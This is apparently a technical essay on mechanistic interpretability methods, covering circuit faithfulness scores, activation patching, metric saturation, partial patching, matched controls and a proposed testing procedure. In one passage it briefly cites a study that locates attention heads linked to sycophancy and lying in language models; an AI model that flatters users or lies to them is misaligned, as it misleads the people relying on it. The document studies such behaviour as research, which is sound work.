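Rai and colleagues excluded a 137th pair because its noise floor, about 122 percentage points, was larger than any realistic shortfall. The pair involved a variant in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is asked which of two objects is in a box of a given colour. The metric was almost the same for the full model and the empty circuit, so the denominator of the faithfulness score was close to zero. The variant's own circuit scored 0.57, and a circuit from another variant scored 2.49, which could have been mistaken for an unusually successful transfer without the noise floor. The model answered only 57% of these questions correctly, which may be why there was so little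 behaviour to recover.

A single circuit can also score well by combining several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit using an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box questions, and the box circuit had 0.12 on addition. The mixture circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, and all but 2% of its edges were in at least one of the single-task circuits. Five percent of this model's edges is about 50,000, ample room for two mechanisms. A high score on a varied dataset therefore doesn't rule out that the model uses different mechanisms on different prompts.

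### How much depends on the cutoff?

Researchers often summarize a circuit by the number of edges it needs to reach a chosen level of faithfulness. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* shows how much the chosen level can matter. It compares two versions of GPT-2 small that were trained further on the same data, one normally and the other adversarially. Adversarial training makes a model robust to small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs. Both versions answer at least 99% of IOI prompts correctly.

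The table gives the smallest tested circuit size that reaches each target. The exact size needed lies between that size and the next smaller one tested.

| Faithfulness target | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model has the smaller circuit at a 70% cutoff, but at 95% it needs about half of the network's edges, eight times as many as the adversarially trained model. At 90% and 95%, the other adversarially trained models also had smaller circuits than the standard model, and the same was true with a second training corpus.

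The plateau makes the standard model's circuit size sensitive to small errors in faithfulness. Raising faithfulness from 90% to 95% takes roughly 12,000 extra edges, so an error of one percentage point could change the estimated size by about 2,400 edges. The same error in the adversarially trained model could change it by about 200. Each crossing comes from one search and one set of 200 prompts. An eightfold difference is unlikely to be noise, but the individual sizes are less precise than they look.

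The area under the faithfulness curve is higher for the standard model (0.87) than for the adversarially trained model (0.60), although the results at 90% and 95% faithfulness are better for the adversarially trained model. That model reaches 95% faithfulness with only 6% of the edges, so if the area weighted every edge equally and the curve did not fall again, its area would be at least about 0.89. The reported 0.60 makes sense only on a logarithmic scale, where going from 10 to 100 edges counts as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. That scale gives more weight to small circuits, where the standard model leads. The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues weights edges equally, so its areas are not comparable with these.

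The paper calls the area a measure of partial recovery and doesn't count anything below 85% as a faithful circuit. That cutoff is a convention, and someone interested in the few most influential edges could reasonably choose a lower one, which would reverse the conclusion about which model is simpler.

### Five edges that recover everything

At the opposite extreme, a curve can reach its ceiling almost immediately. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied how language models rate text on a scale from 1 to 5. They denoised the highest-ranked edges together and measured the median share of the gap in expected rating that this restored. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, at most 200 edges restored nearly all of the gap. In Gemma-3-27B, five edges were enough on a task that involves judging the quality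 of open-ended answers.

Feldhus and colleagues take a curve that levels off near 1 as a sign that the circuit fully captures how the model evaluates text. They add that the result isn't just due to using few edges, because random edges recover almost nothing. But five random edges in a network this large will almost never be relevant, so the comparison rules out very little.

More likely, some of the five edges are close to the output. If a restored edge carries a value stored from the clean run, that value includes the result of everything the model computed before that point. Restoring an edge that carries a nearly finished rating could therefore recover the whole gap, but it would tell us little about how the model arrived at the rating, which would take far more than five edges to compute.

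Feldhus and colleagues also report that larger models send the judgment through several equivalent pathways. They say this is why the top edges in these models vary between halves of the data while the components stay largely the same. If so, restoring one pathway could be sufficient even when others exist, as with denoising one branch of an OR gate. This explanation fits the five-edge result but undermines the claim that the five edges fully capture the behaviour. Noising those edges would test whether the other pathways can carry the rating without them.

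A median close to 1 also leaves room for almost half of the prompt pairs to be far from it.

### Hypothesis tests and worst cases

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) evaluates circuits more strictly than an average score does, by turning three common claims about circuits into statistical tests. The tests check whether the circuit performs as well as the full model, whether removing it eliminates the behaviour, and whether it contains unnecessary edges. Less demanding versions check only whether the circuit does better than random circuits, or whether removing it does more damage than removing random ones.

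Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. Circuits that researchers had built into a model met the ideal criteria, while circuits discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. It is reassuring that circuits known to be correct pass the tests. But as Méloux and colleagues point out, the tests take the circuit as fixed. A circuit could pass all of them and still overlap little with the circuit found using another sample.

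No small circuit matches a large model exactly, so a test of exact equality would reject every discovered circuit given enough prompts. With very few prompts, it would reject almost none. The size of the difference, with a confidence interval, is therefore more informative than a pass or fail.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, look at the worst prompts instead of the average. They measured the KL divergence between the full model and the published IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits, and examined the inputs where it was largest. The IOI and docstring circuits behaved very differently from the model on some perfectly ordinary prompts from their own tasks. Such failures matter a great deal to anyone who wants to use a circuit to predict what a model will do in a particular case.

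The worst score is hard to compare between studies because it can only get worse as researchers test more prompts. A high percentile, such as the 99th, does not have this problem. The worst cases also depend on which activations replace those outside the circuit, so a prompt may fail because of an unlucky replacement. Testing each prompt with several replacements would separate these failures from those caused by the prompt itself. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites both proposals as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests, but its own comparison with random circuits is closer to Shi and colleagues' less demanding tests.

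## How can one test whether a localization survives a change in effect size?

A saturated score depends on how large the effect is. To check a localization for this problem, a researcher can make the effect smaller, repeat the patching, and check whether each component keeps its rank and its share of the gap.

In the sigmoid example, components A, B and C supply 50%, 25% and 25% of a clean logit difference of 8. The table shows each component's share of the gap in probability as the clean logit difference shrinks and those proportions stay fixed.

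| Clean logit difference | Denoising A | Denoising B or C | Sum of all three | Noising A | Noising B or C | Sum of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96% | 76% | 249% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 79% | 48% | 175% | 21% | 6% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 32% | 125% | 39% | 17% | 73% |
| 1 | 53% | 27% | 107% | 47% | 22% | 92% |

Measured in logit difference, the shares would be 50%, 25% and 100% in every row, in both directions. The probability shares approach those values as the effect shrinks, from above under denoising and from below under noising. A researcher who saw A's share fall from 96% to 61% would know that neither number was a fixed property of A.

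But the ranking is the same in every row, so checking only whether A stays first would miss the problem. Saturated denoising shares can also sum to less than 100%. If the logit difference runs from −4 to 4, as it might with swapped names, denoising B recovers only 10% of the probability gap and the three shares sum to 71%.

In a real model, there are four ways to change the effect size:

| Method | What changes | Main weakness |
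|---|---|---|
| Partial patching | The activations | The model may never produce the blended activations itself |
| Weaker-contrast prompts | The prompts | The weaker contrast may involve different components |
| Grouping by gap | Which prompts go into each average | The groups may differ in other ways |
| Another output metric | Only how the researcher reads the output | It can't detect saturation inside the network |

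### Partial patching

In partial patching, the researcher moves an activation only a fraction α of the way. For denoising, we have:

patched activation = corrupted activation + α × (clean activation − corrupted activation)

An α of 1 gives an ordinary patch. Plotting the metric against α gives a dose-response curve, which is a straight line if the effect is proportional to α. With a clean logit difference of 8, denoising A at α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 recovers 46%, 76%, 91% and 96% of the probability gap. Denoising B recovers 25%, 46%, 64% and 76%. At α = 0.25, A's effect is 1.9 times B's, close to the true ratio of 2. At α = 1, it is only 1.3 times B's.

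Intermediate doses are more informative than very small ones because they show where the curve bends. When α is tiny, the effect is just the gradient times the distance, so the test reduces to attribution patching and has the same blind spots.

Partial patching shrinks the effect of one patch but leaves the gap at 8. The researcher could shrink the gap too, as in the first table, by blending the token embeddings of the two prompts, treating the run on the blend as a new clean run, and taking full patches from it. The components would keep their proportions only if everything before them responded roughly linearly to the blend.

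Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, used partial patching to study how models correctly answer damaged questions, such as those with letters scrambled inside words. They moved the activation at the last position 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the way from its clean to its corrupted value, and compared the change in the answer's logit with a linear prediction from the gradient.

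At 25% strength, the prediction was close to the actual change. At full strength, the errors were much larger for questions that the damage caused the model to get wrong than for those it still got right, about six to eight times as large in the final layer. The results suggest that a quarter-strength patch can stay within a nearly linear range while the full patch goes beyond it.

Garg and Beck also report that the ratio of the two groups' errors grew from about 2 at a quarter of the distance to about 4 at the full distance. They argue that this growth is evidence of curvature and not just of larger displacements. But if both groups' errors grew with α², as simple curvature predicts, the ratio would stay constant. A growing ratio means that the errors for failed questions rise faster than α². Either a threshold or larger displacements that move the failed questions further along the same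 curve could cause this.

This experiment isn't a localization test by itself because it doesn't compare components. In the closest precedent, Vaidvanathan and colleagues moved six heads gradually and found that interactions grew with distance.

Some researchers instead patch past the clean value. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic identity, reports patches at α = 1 and α = 5. Amplification can make a weak effect visible, but α = 5 moves the activation five times as far as α = 1, well outside the range between the two prompts. An effect that appears only there is therefore poor evidence about how the model normally works.

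### Prompts with a weaker contrast

Prompts with a weaker contrast avoid blended activations because each activation comes from a real prompt. In the greater-than task, for example, a researcher could corrupt a sentence by changing 1745 to 1740 instead of 1701. Only the endings 41 to 45 would then change from wrong to right, instead of 02 to 45, so the gap between the outputs for the original and corrupted sentences should be smaller.

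The researcher still has to measure the gap, because a prompt that looks like a weaker contrast may change behaviour more. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models could answer a question themselves or consult an expert for a penalty in points. Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.1 points made Qwen3-4B ask for help 5.0 percentage points more often. Raising it to 1.5 points, at which every request loses points, reduced asking by at most 2.1 percentage points in the three models tested.

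A graded series of prompts can help by varying the effect size. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, gave models questions with an unstated requirement, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. They added hints at five levels, with three kinds of matched control text at each level above the first. Accuracy rose with every level in all six models that received all five, while accuracy with the control text stayed within 0.04 of the starting accuracy.

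Li and colleagues patched in activations only from prompts that stated the requirement outright, not from every level of this ladder. In Qwen3-14B, this shifted the log-probability difference between the right answer and the tempting one by 6.4 when the requirement applied and by −0.84 when it did not. Patching from each level would make the experiment an effect-size test. If the patched layer carries the requirement, the effect of patching it should grow as the hints become stronger.

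One of Garg and Beck's experiments comes closer to repeating a localization at several effect sizes. They trained a ten-layer transformer to continue number sequences, corrupted some of the numbers, and replaced the attention patterns of all eight heads in one layer at a time with uniform attention. The table gives the accuracy averaged over the ten choices of layer.

| Numbers corrupted | No ablation | One layer's heads ablated |
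|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 22.5% |

They conclude that the model's ability to cope with corruption doesn't depend on any one layer's heads. The averages look similar at all three levels, but the three rows aren't equally strong evidence. If ablating one layer reduced accuracy to zero, the average would fall by about 9.5 points in the first row and only 2.3 points in the last. Repeating a test at a weaker effect is of little use if a failure would barely change the result.

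### Grouping prompts by their gap

Grouping needs no new runs. The researcher sorts the prompts by their gap, divides them into, say, five groups, and calculates each component's share within each group as a ratio of means.

A scatter plot of raw effects against gaps shows the same thing in more detail. The points fall along a straight line through the origin if the component always recovers the same share, and level off at large gaps if its effect saturates.

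*Layer of Truth* (2025) reports such a relationship in models whose further training included false statements. Patching had less effect on the statements where the model most strongly preferred the false version. If the patch recovered a fixed share of the gap, it should have had more effect on these statements, because a stronger preference normally means a larger gap. The share recovered therefore seems to depend on the size of the gap, although these statements may also differ from the others in other ways.

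*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies why models sometimes say a word they have been told to avoid. It patched 250 prompts, 50 from each of five groups that differ in how strongly the context suggests the forbidden word. Equal groups keep the most common kind of prompt from dominating the average. But the paper measures patch effects by the word's probability, which has little room to fall in the group with the weakest contexts and little room to rise in the group with the strongest. Comparing effects across groups would therefore mix differences in mechanism with differences in the slope of the metric.

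Prompts with a tiny gap need separate treatment. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), which studies where models act on a conversation partner's expertise, drops the 20.1% of layer and conversation-turn combinations whose gap is below 0.05. Dropping them makes sense for a recovery fraction, but they are the weakest effects available, so for an effect-size test it would be better to keep them as a separate group and report raw changes.

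A pattern can also hold in every group and still be misleading. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) examines an apparent specialization of layers that appeared in all three models tested, on both easy and hard problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions. The pattern remained when the perturbations were equal in size across domains. Yet the paper attributes it to differences between the tokens the models had to predict. Neither check changed those tokens, so neither could have exposed the cause.

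### Reading the same runs with another metric

The easiest check is to recalculate the shares from the same outputs with a metric that doesn't saturate. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of character counting, uses logits for patching because they give more stable recovery scores, and probabilities to describe the final output.

You and colleagues swapped activations between versions of the same question, such as one with a consultation cost and one without. They report both the decision margin, which is continuous, and the help-seeking rate, which is the share of questions on which the model asks for help. In 18 of 36 comparisons, patches in both directions produced significant changes in the margin, as predicted. The help-seeking rate is a threshold measure, like accuracy, so the same shift in margin can change the rate a lot in one model and hardly at all in another.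 At the highest consultation cost, Qwen3-4B still asked for help on 58% of questions and SmolLM3-3B on 7%.

If the logit shares stay fixed while the probability shares change, as in the first table, the output metric explains the discrepancy. Even if the two metrics agree, the network itself may still saturate, because both would be computed from the same flattened signal.

### Joint patches

Shrinking the effect doesn't expose every kind of redundancy. Suppose the metric is the larger of two signals, and both signals are α on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted run. The gap is α, and denoising either signal recovers 100% of it, so the shares sum to 200% at every effect size.

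Stable shares don't show that components contribute independently, because the shares also stay the same at every value of α if the metric is the product of the two signals, as in the AND gate. The shares do change if the metric is x + y − xy, a smooth version of an OR gate. Denoising one signal then recovers 100% of the gap at full strength, 67% at half strength and 57% at a quarter.

To check that, the researcher has to patch the components together:

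additivity error = effect of the joint patch − sum of the separate effects

When the metric is the larger of two signals, the joint patch recovers 100% of the gap and the separate effects sum to 200%, so the error is −100 percentage points. In the sigmoid example, denoising A and B together recovers almost 100% of the probability gap, while their separate effects sum to more than 170%. Measured in logits, the joint patch recovers 75% of the gap, which is exactly the sum of the separate effects.

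*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports a nearly additive case. In 31 small models with sparse attention in the first layer, patching that layer's attention recovered much of the difference between two inputs. Patching the second layer's attention recovered almost none, and patching both recovered the same amount as patching the first alone, as expected if their effects add.

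The three-position patch in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* recovered 92–106% of the gap in five models, compared with 59–89% for the best pair of positions. Patching the third position along with the other two therefore increases recovery, but we can't tell whether the effects are additive without comparing the joint patch's effect with the sum of the single-position effects. The comparison slightly favours the triple because it uses the layer where the triple worked best, but the triple's average advantage remained positive in all five models on held-out items.

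Patching more activations doesn't necessarily produce a larger effect. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studies how audio-language models use tone of voice. Patching only the answer position shifted the output in the expected direction, but patching every position in the same layer sometimes shifted it the opposite way.

### Matched controls

Small effects are harder to distinguish from the disturbance any patch might cause, so one should repeat the controls at each effect size.

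The simplest control is self-replacement, which overwrites an activation with its own stored value. The output should not change, and if it does, there is a bug. *Encoded Early, Used Late* checks both ends of its recovery scale. Patching between identical conversations gives exactly zero, and patching at the layer where the paper reads the result gives an average of 1.01.

Unusual recovery values can reveal a faulty patch, but they need careful interpretation. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) found a recovery of about 1.0 or more at every layer of StableLM-2 1.6B and concluded that the patch was invalid. It argued that a patch at the first layer can't supply the later computation and that recovery can't legitimately exceed 1.

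Neither reason holds in general. Replacing the entire residual stream at all positions makes the later layers repeat the clean computation, so recovery should be exactly 1 at every layer. Recovery can exceed 1 when a patch leaves out a suppressive component. But average recovery on the paper's control questions was 1.38, which replacing the whole stream couldn't produce. A bug is therefore plausible, and self-replacement would be a good way to look for one.

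Comparing a patch with random changes of the same size tests whether any change that large would have the same effect. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) compares every real patch with 32 random changes of exactly the same length, one patch that carries a different operation, and four patches that should have no effect. If the real patch were no different from the random ones, it would have the largest effect of the 33 about 3% of the time.

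Matching the random control to the removed heads by size can change the conclusion considerably. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) removes heads that it links to both sycophancy and lying, and compares the result with two controls. One removes the same number of random heads, and the other also matches the size of the heads' output weights. The table shows the change in logit difference.

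| Model | Linked heads | Random heads, same number | Random heads, matched weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.22 | +0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.01 | +0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +0.73 | +2.98 |

The paper says these margins rule out the size of the heads' outputs as the cause. That is convincing for Gemma and Qwen, but in Mistral the matched heads reproduce more than two thirds of the effect. Large output weights also don't guarantee large outputs on a particular prompt, so matching heads by their activations would be better.

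Mismatched donors are real activations from the wrong prompt, so they are more like the model's usual activations than random noise is. *RouteVerify* (2026), which studies how models check individual reasoning steps, takes them from other problems whose errors are similar in type and position. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) also uses donors that have the same answer but require a different computation. If such a donor works equally well, the patch may be transferring the answer rather than the computation. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) attributes an effect to its circuit only if the matched donor outperforms both a donor with different tokens and a patch of random heads outside the circuit.

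Subtracting a control that has a large effect also changes the shares. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026), patches in the early layers of Qwen2.5-14B fixed 73.1% of failed examples, patches in the late layers fixed 42.3%, and random patches fixed 20.5%. Subtracting the random patches' rate from both raises the ratio of early to late from 1.7 to 2.4. This correction is rough, because some of the examples that a random patch fixes might also respond to the real one.

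"Equal size" can mean several things. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, which represent an activation as a combination of a few learned features. Different ways of calculating the combination give patches of different sizes, so the researchers rescaled each patch to match a reference patch, either in length or in the KL divergence it caused in the output.

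On 304 new inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, the effect differed from the reference by an average of 0.181 logits after matching length and 0.021 after matching KL divergence. The reference patch changed the model's preferred answer on 175 inputs. Matching length lost 11 of these changes and added one elsewhere, while matching KL divergence preserved them all. But on 24 inputs about gender agreement, matching length separately at each token position gave the results closest to the reference.

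Matching KL divergence uses the output that the researcher wants to explain, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic. For localization, it would also remove much of the difference in importance that the researcher wants to measure. Random changes of equal length are therefore the better control for comparing components, as long as their length shrinks with the dose.

### A procedure

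A researcher could put these pieces together as follows:

1. Choose the prompts, components, metric and doses in advance, along with the number of top components to compare.
2. Record the gap for every prompt, and store the logits and log-probabilities of both answers.
3. Patch every component at full strength, in both directions.
4. Repeat at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.
5. Calculate the shares within groups of prompts with similar gaps. If possible, repeat the full patches on a separate set of prompts with a weaker contrast.
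6. Compare the shares, the rank correlation and the overlap of the top components between effect sizes.
7. Patch the top components together, and run the controls at each effect size.
8. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling the prompts.

Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at four doses in two directions takes 1,152 patched runs per pair of prompts. In a larger model, the researcher could run the intermediate doses only for the top components and a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, the researcher could not discover that a low-ranked component matters more at a smaller effect size.

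Rank correlation includes every head, but the order of the many heads with almost no effect is mostly noise, so it helps to also measure the overlap between the two lists of top ten heads. Two random lists of ten from 144 heads have 0.7 heads in common on average, so an overlap of eight is far above chance. But the overlap leaves out everything outside the top ten, and neither measure detects when heads' shares of the effect shrink without changing order.

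The researcher can also measure how much the results vary when the effect size stays the same, by splitting the prompts at random and comparing the two halves. If the two halves have a rank correlation of 0.8, a rank correlation of 0.78 between results at different effect sizes is no evidence of a change. Both comparisons should use the same number of prompts per ranking, because smaller samples give noisier rankings.

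To get confidence intervals, the researcher draws a bootstrap sample of prompts, recalculates the shares at both effect sizes on that sample, and records the difference. Repeating this a few thousand times gives an interval for the change in each share. Prompts built from the same source should be resampled together. *RouteVerify*, for example, has 290 pairs from 235 problems, so it resamples problems instead of pairs, and does this 50,000 times.

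A weaker effect also makes the shares less precise. Suppose a patch's effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits across 100 prompts. The standard error of the mean effect is then 0.05 logits, which is 0.6% of a gap of 8 logits but 5% of a gap of 1. A confidence interval that includes zero may result only from having too few prompts.

Many parts of this procedure are established practice, including logit difference, patching in both directions, self-replacement, random and mismatched controls, and bootstrap intervals. Researchers have also used partial patching to study curvature. Using changes in every component's share across several effect sizes to diagnose saturation follows mainly from the arithmetic above. None of the experiments described here includes the whole test, so nobody has shown how often it would overturn a published localization.

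### Reading the results

| As the effect shrinks | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Logit shares hold, but probability shares change | The output metric saturates | Report the logit shares |
| Logit shares hold, and joint patches match the sums | The contributions roughly add in this range | Test a different kind of prompt |
| Logit shares hold, but joint patches don't match the sums | Overlap or dependence that scales with the effect | Patch groups of components |
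| Denoising and noising shares move closer together | Curvature or interactions at full strength | Find where the dose-response curves bend |
| An effect disappears below a certain dose | A threshold, or too little precision | Add doses near the change, and more prompts |
| Rankings differ between gap groups, but not between doses within a group | The groups may use different mechanisms | Search for a circuit in each group |
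| Real patches do no better than controls | No evidence for the localization at that effect size | Check the patch and the sample size |

Raw effects will normally shrink in all of these cases, so a smaller effect doesn't by itself count against a component. A similar issue arises in probing, which trains a simple classifier or regression to read information from a model's activations. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, but the best score possible from the input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. After subtracting what simple inputs could already predict, the probe recovered 78% of the available range before the change and 82% after it, so the drop came from the data and not from a worse representation.

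### Thresholds and unnatural activations

The test is hard to interpret mainly because a real mechanism can depend on effect size. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes a simple model in which a decision flips when a score crosses zero. In one case, the score starts at −1 and patching any single component adds 1.5, which is enough to flip the decision.

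Suppose there are two such components. With both in place, the score is 2, and removing one leaves 0.5, so neither is necessary for the decision. If we halve both contributions to 0.75, the score is 0.5 with both in place and −0.25 with only one, so both are necessary. The components are therefore interchangeable at full strength but jointly necessary at half strength.

Attention can produce a similar threshold. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that a small attention weight w becomes large only after the attention score rises by about log(1/w). For w = 0.01, this rise is 4.6 and brings the weight to 0.50, but half of it brings the weight to only 0.09. A half-strength patch could therefore miss most of the effect of a component that works by redirecting attention.

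A researcher can test this explanation by repeating the patch with the attention weights held fixed. When Tanyel and Ayvaz did this for patches of a whole internal state, 90% of the effect remained, so little of it depended on changes in attention. If fixing the weights removes a sudden rise from the dose-response curve, the threshold is probably in the attention; otherwise, the rise must come from somewhere else, such as an MLP layer.

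Blending two activations can produce a shorter vector. If both have length 1 and are at right angles, their midpoint has length 0.71. A later normalization step may scale it back up, so moving halfway between the activations need not halve the strength of the intervention. The researcher can record the lengths or rescale the blend, but a vector of normal length may still be one that the model never produces.

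Even ordinary patching can put a model into an unusual state. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a clean activation may not fit the corrupted context. Zhang and Nanda report tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting prompts also put models into unusual states. Partial patching adds another risk, because the patched activation itself may not be one that any prompt produces.

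Weaker-contrast prompts and gap groups use natural activations, but they change the set of prompts under study. Prompts with a small gap may contain rarer names, or the model may barely perform the task on them. Matching the groups on features such as sentence template and name frequency reduces this problem, as does running partial patches within each group.

The methods are more convincing together because they have different weaknesses. If A's logit share falls from 60% to 30% both under partial patching and on matched prompts with a weaker contrast, unnatural activations probably don't fully explain the drop. If it falls only under partial patching, the blended activations are a more likely cause, and the full-strength result may better describe what the model does on real prompts.
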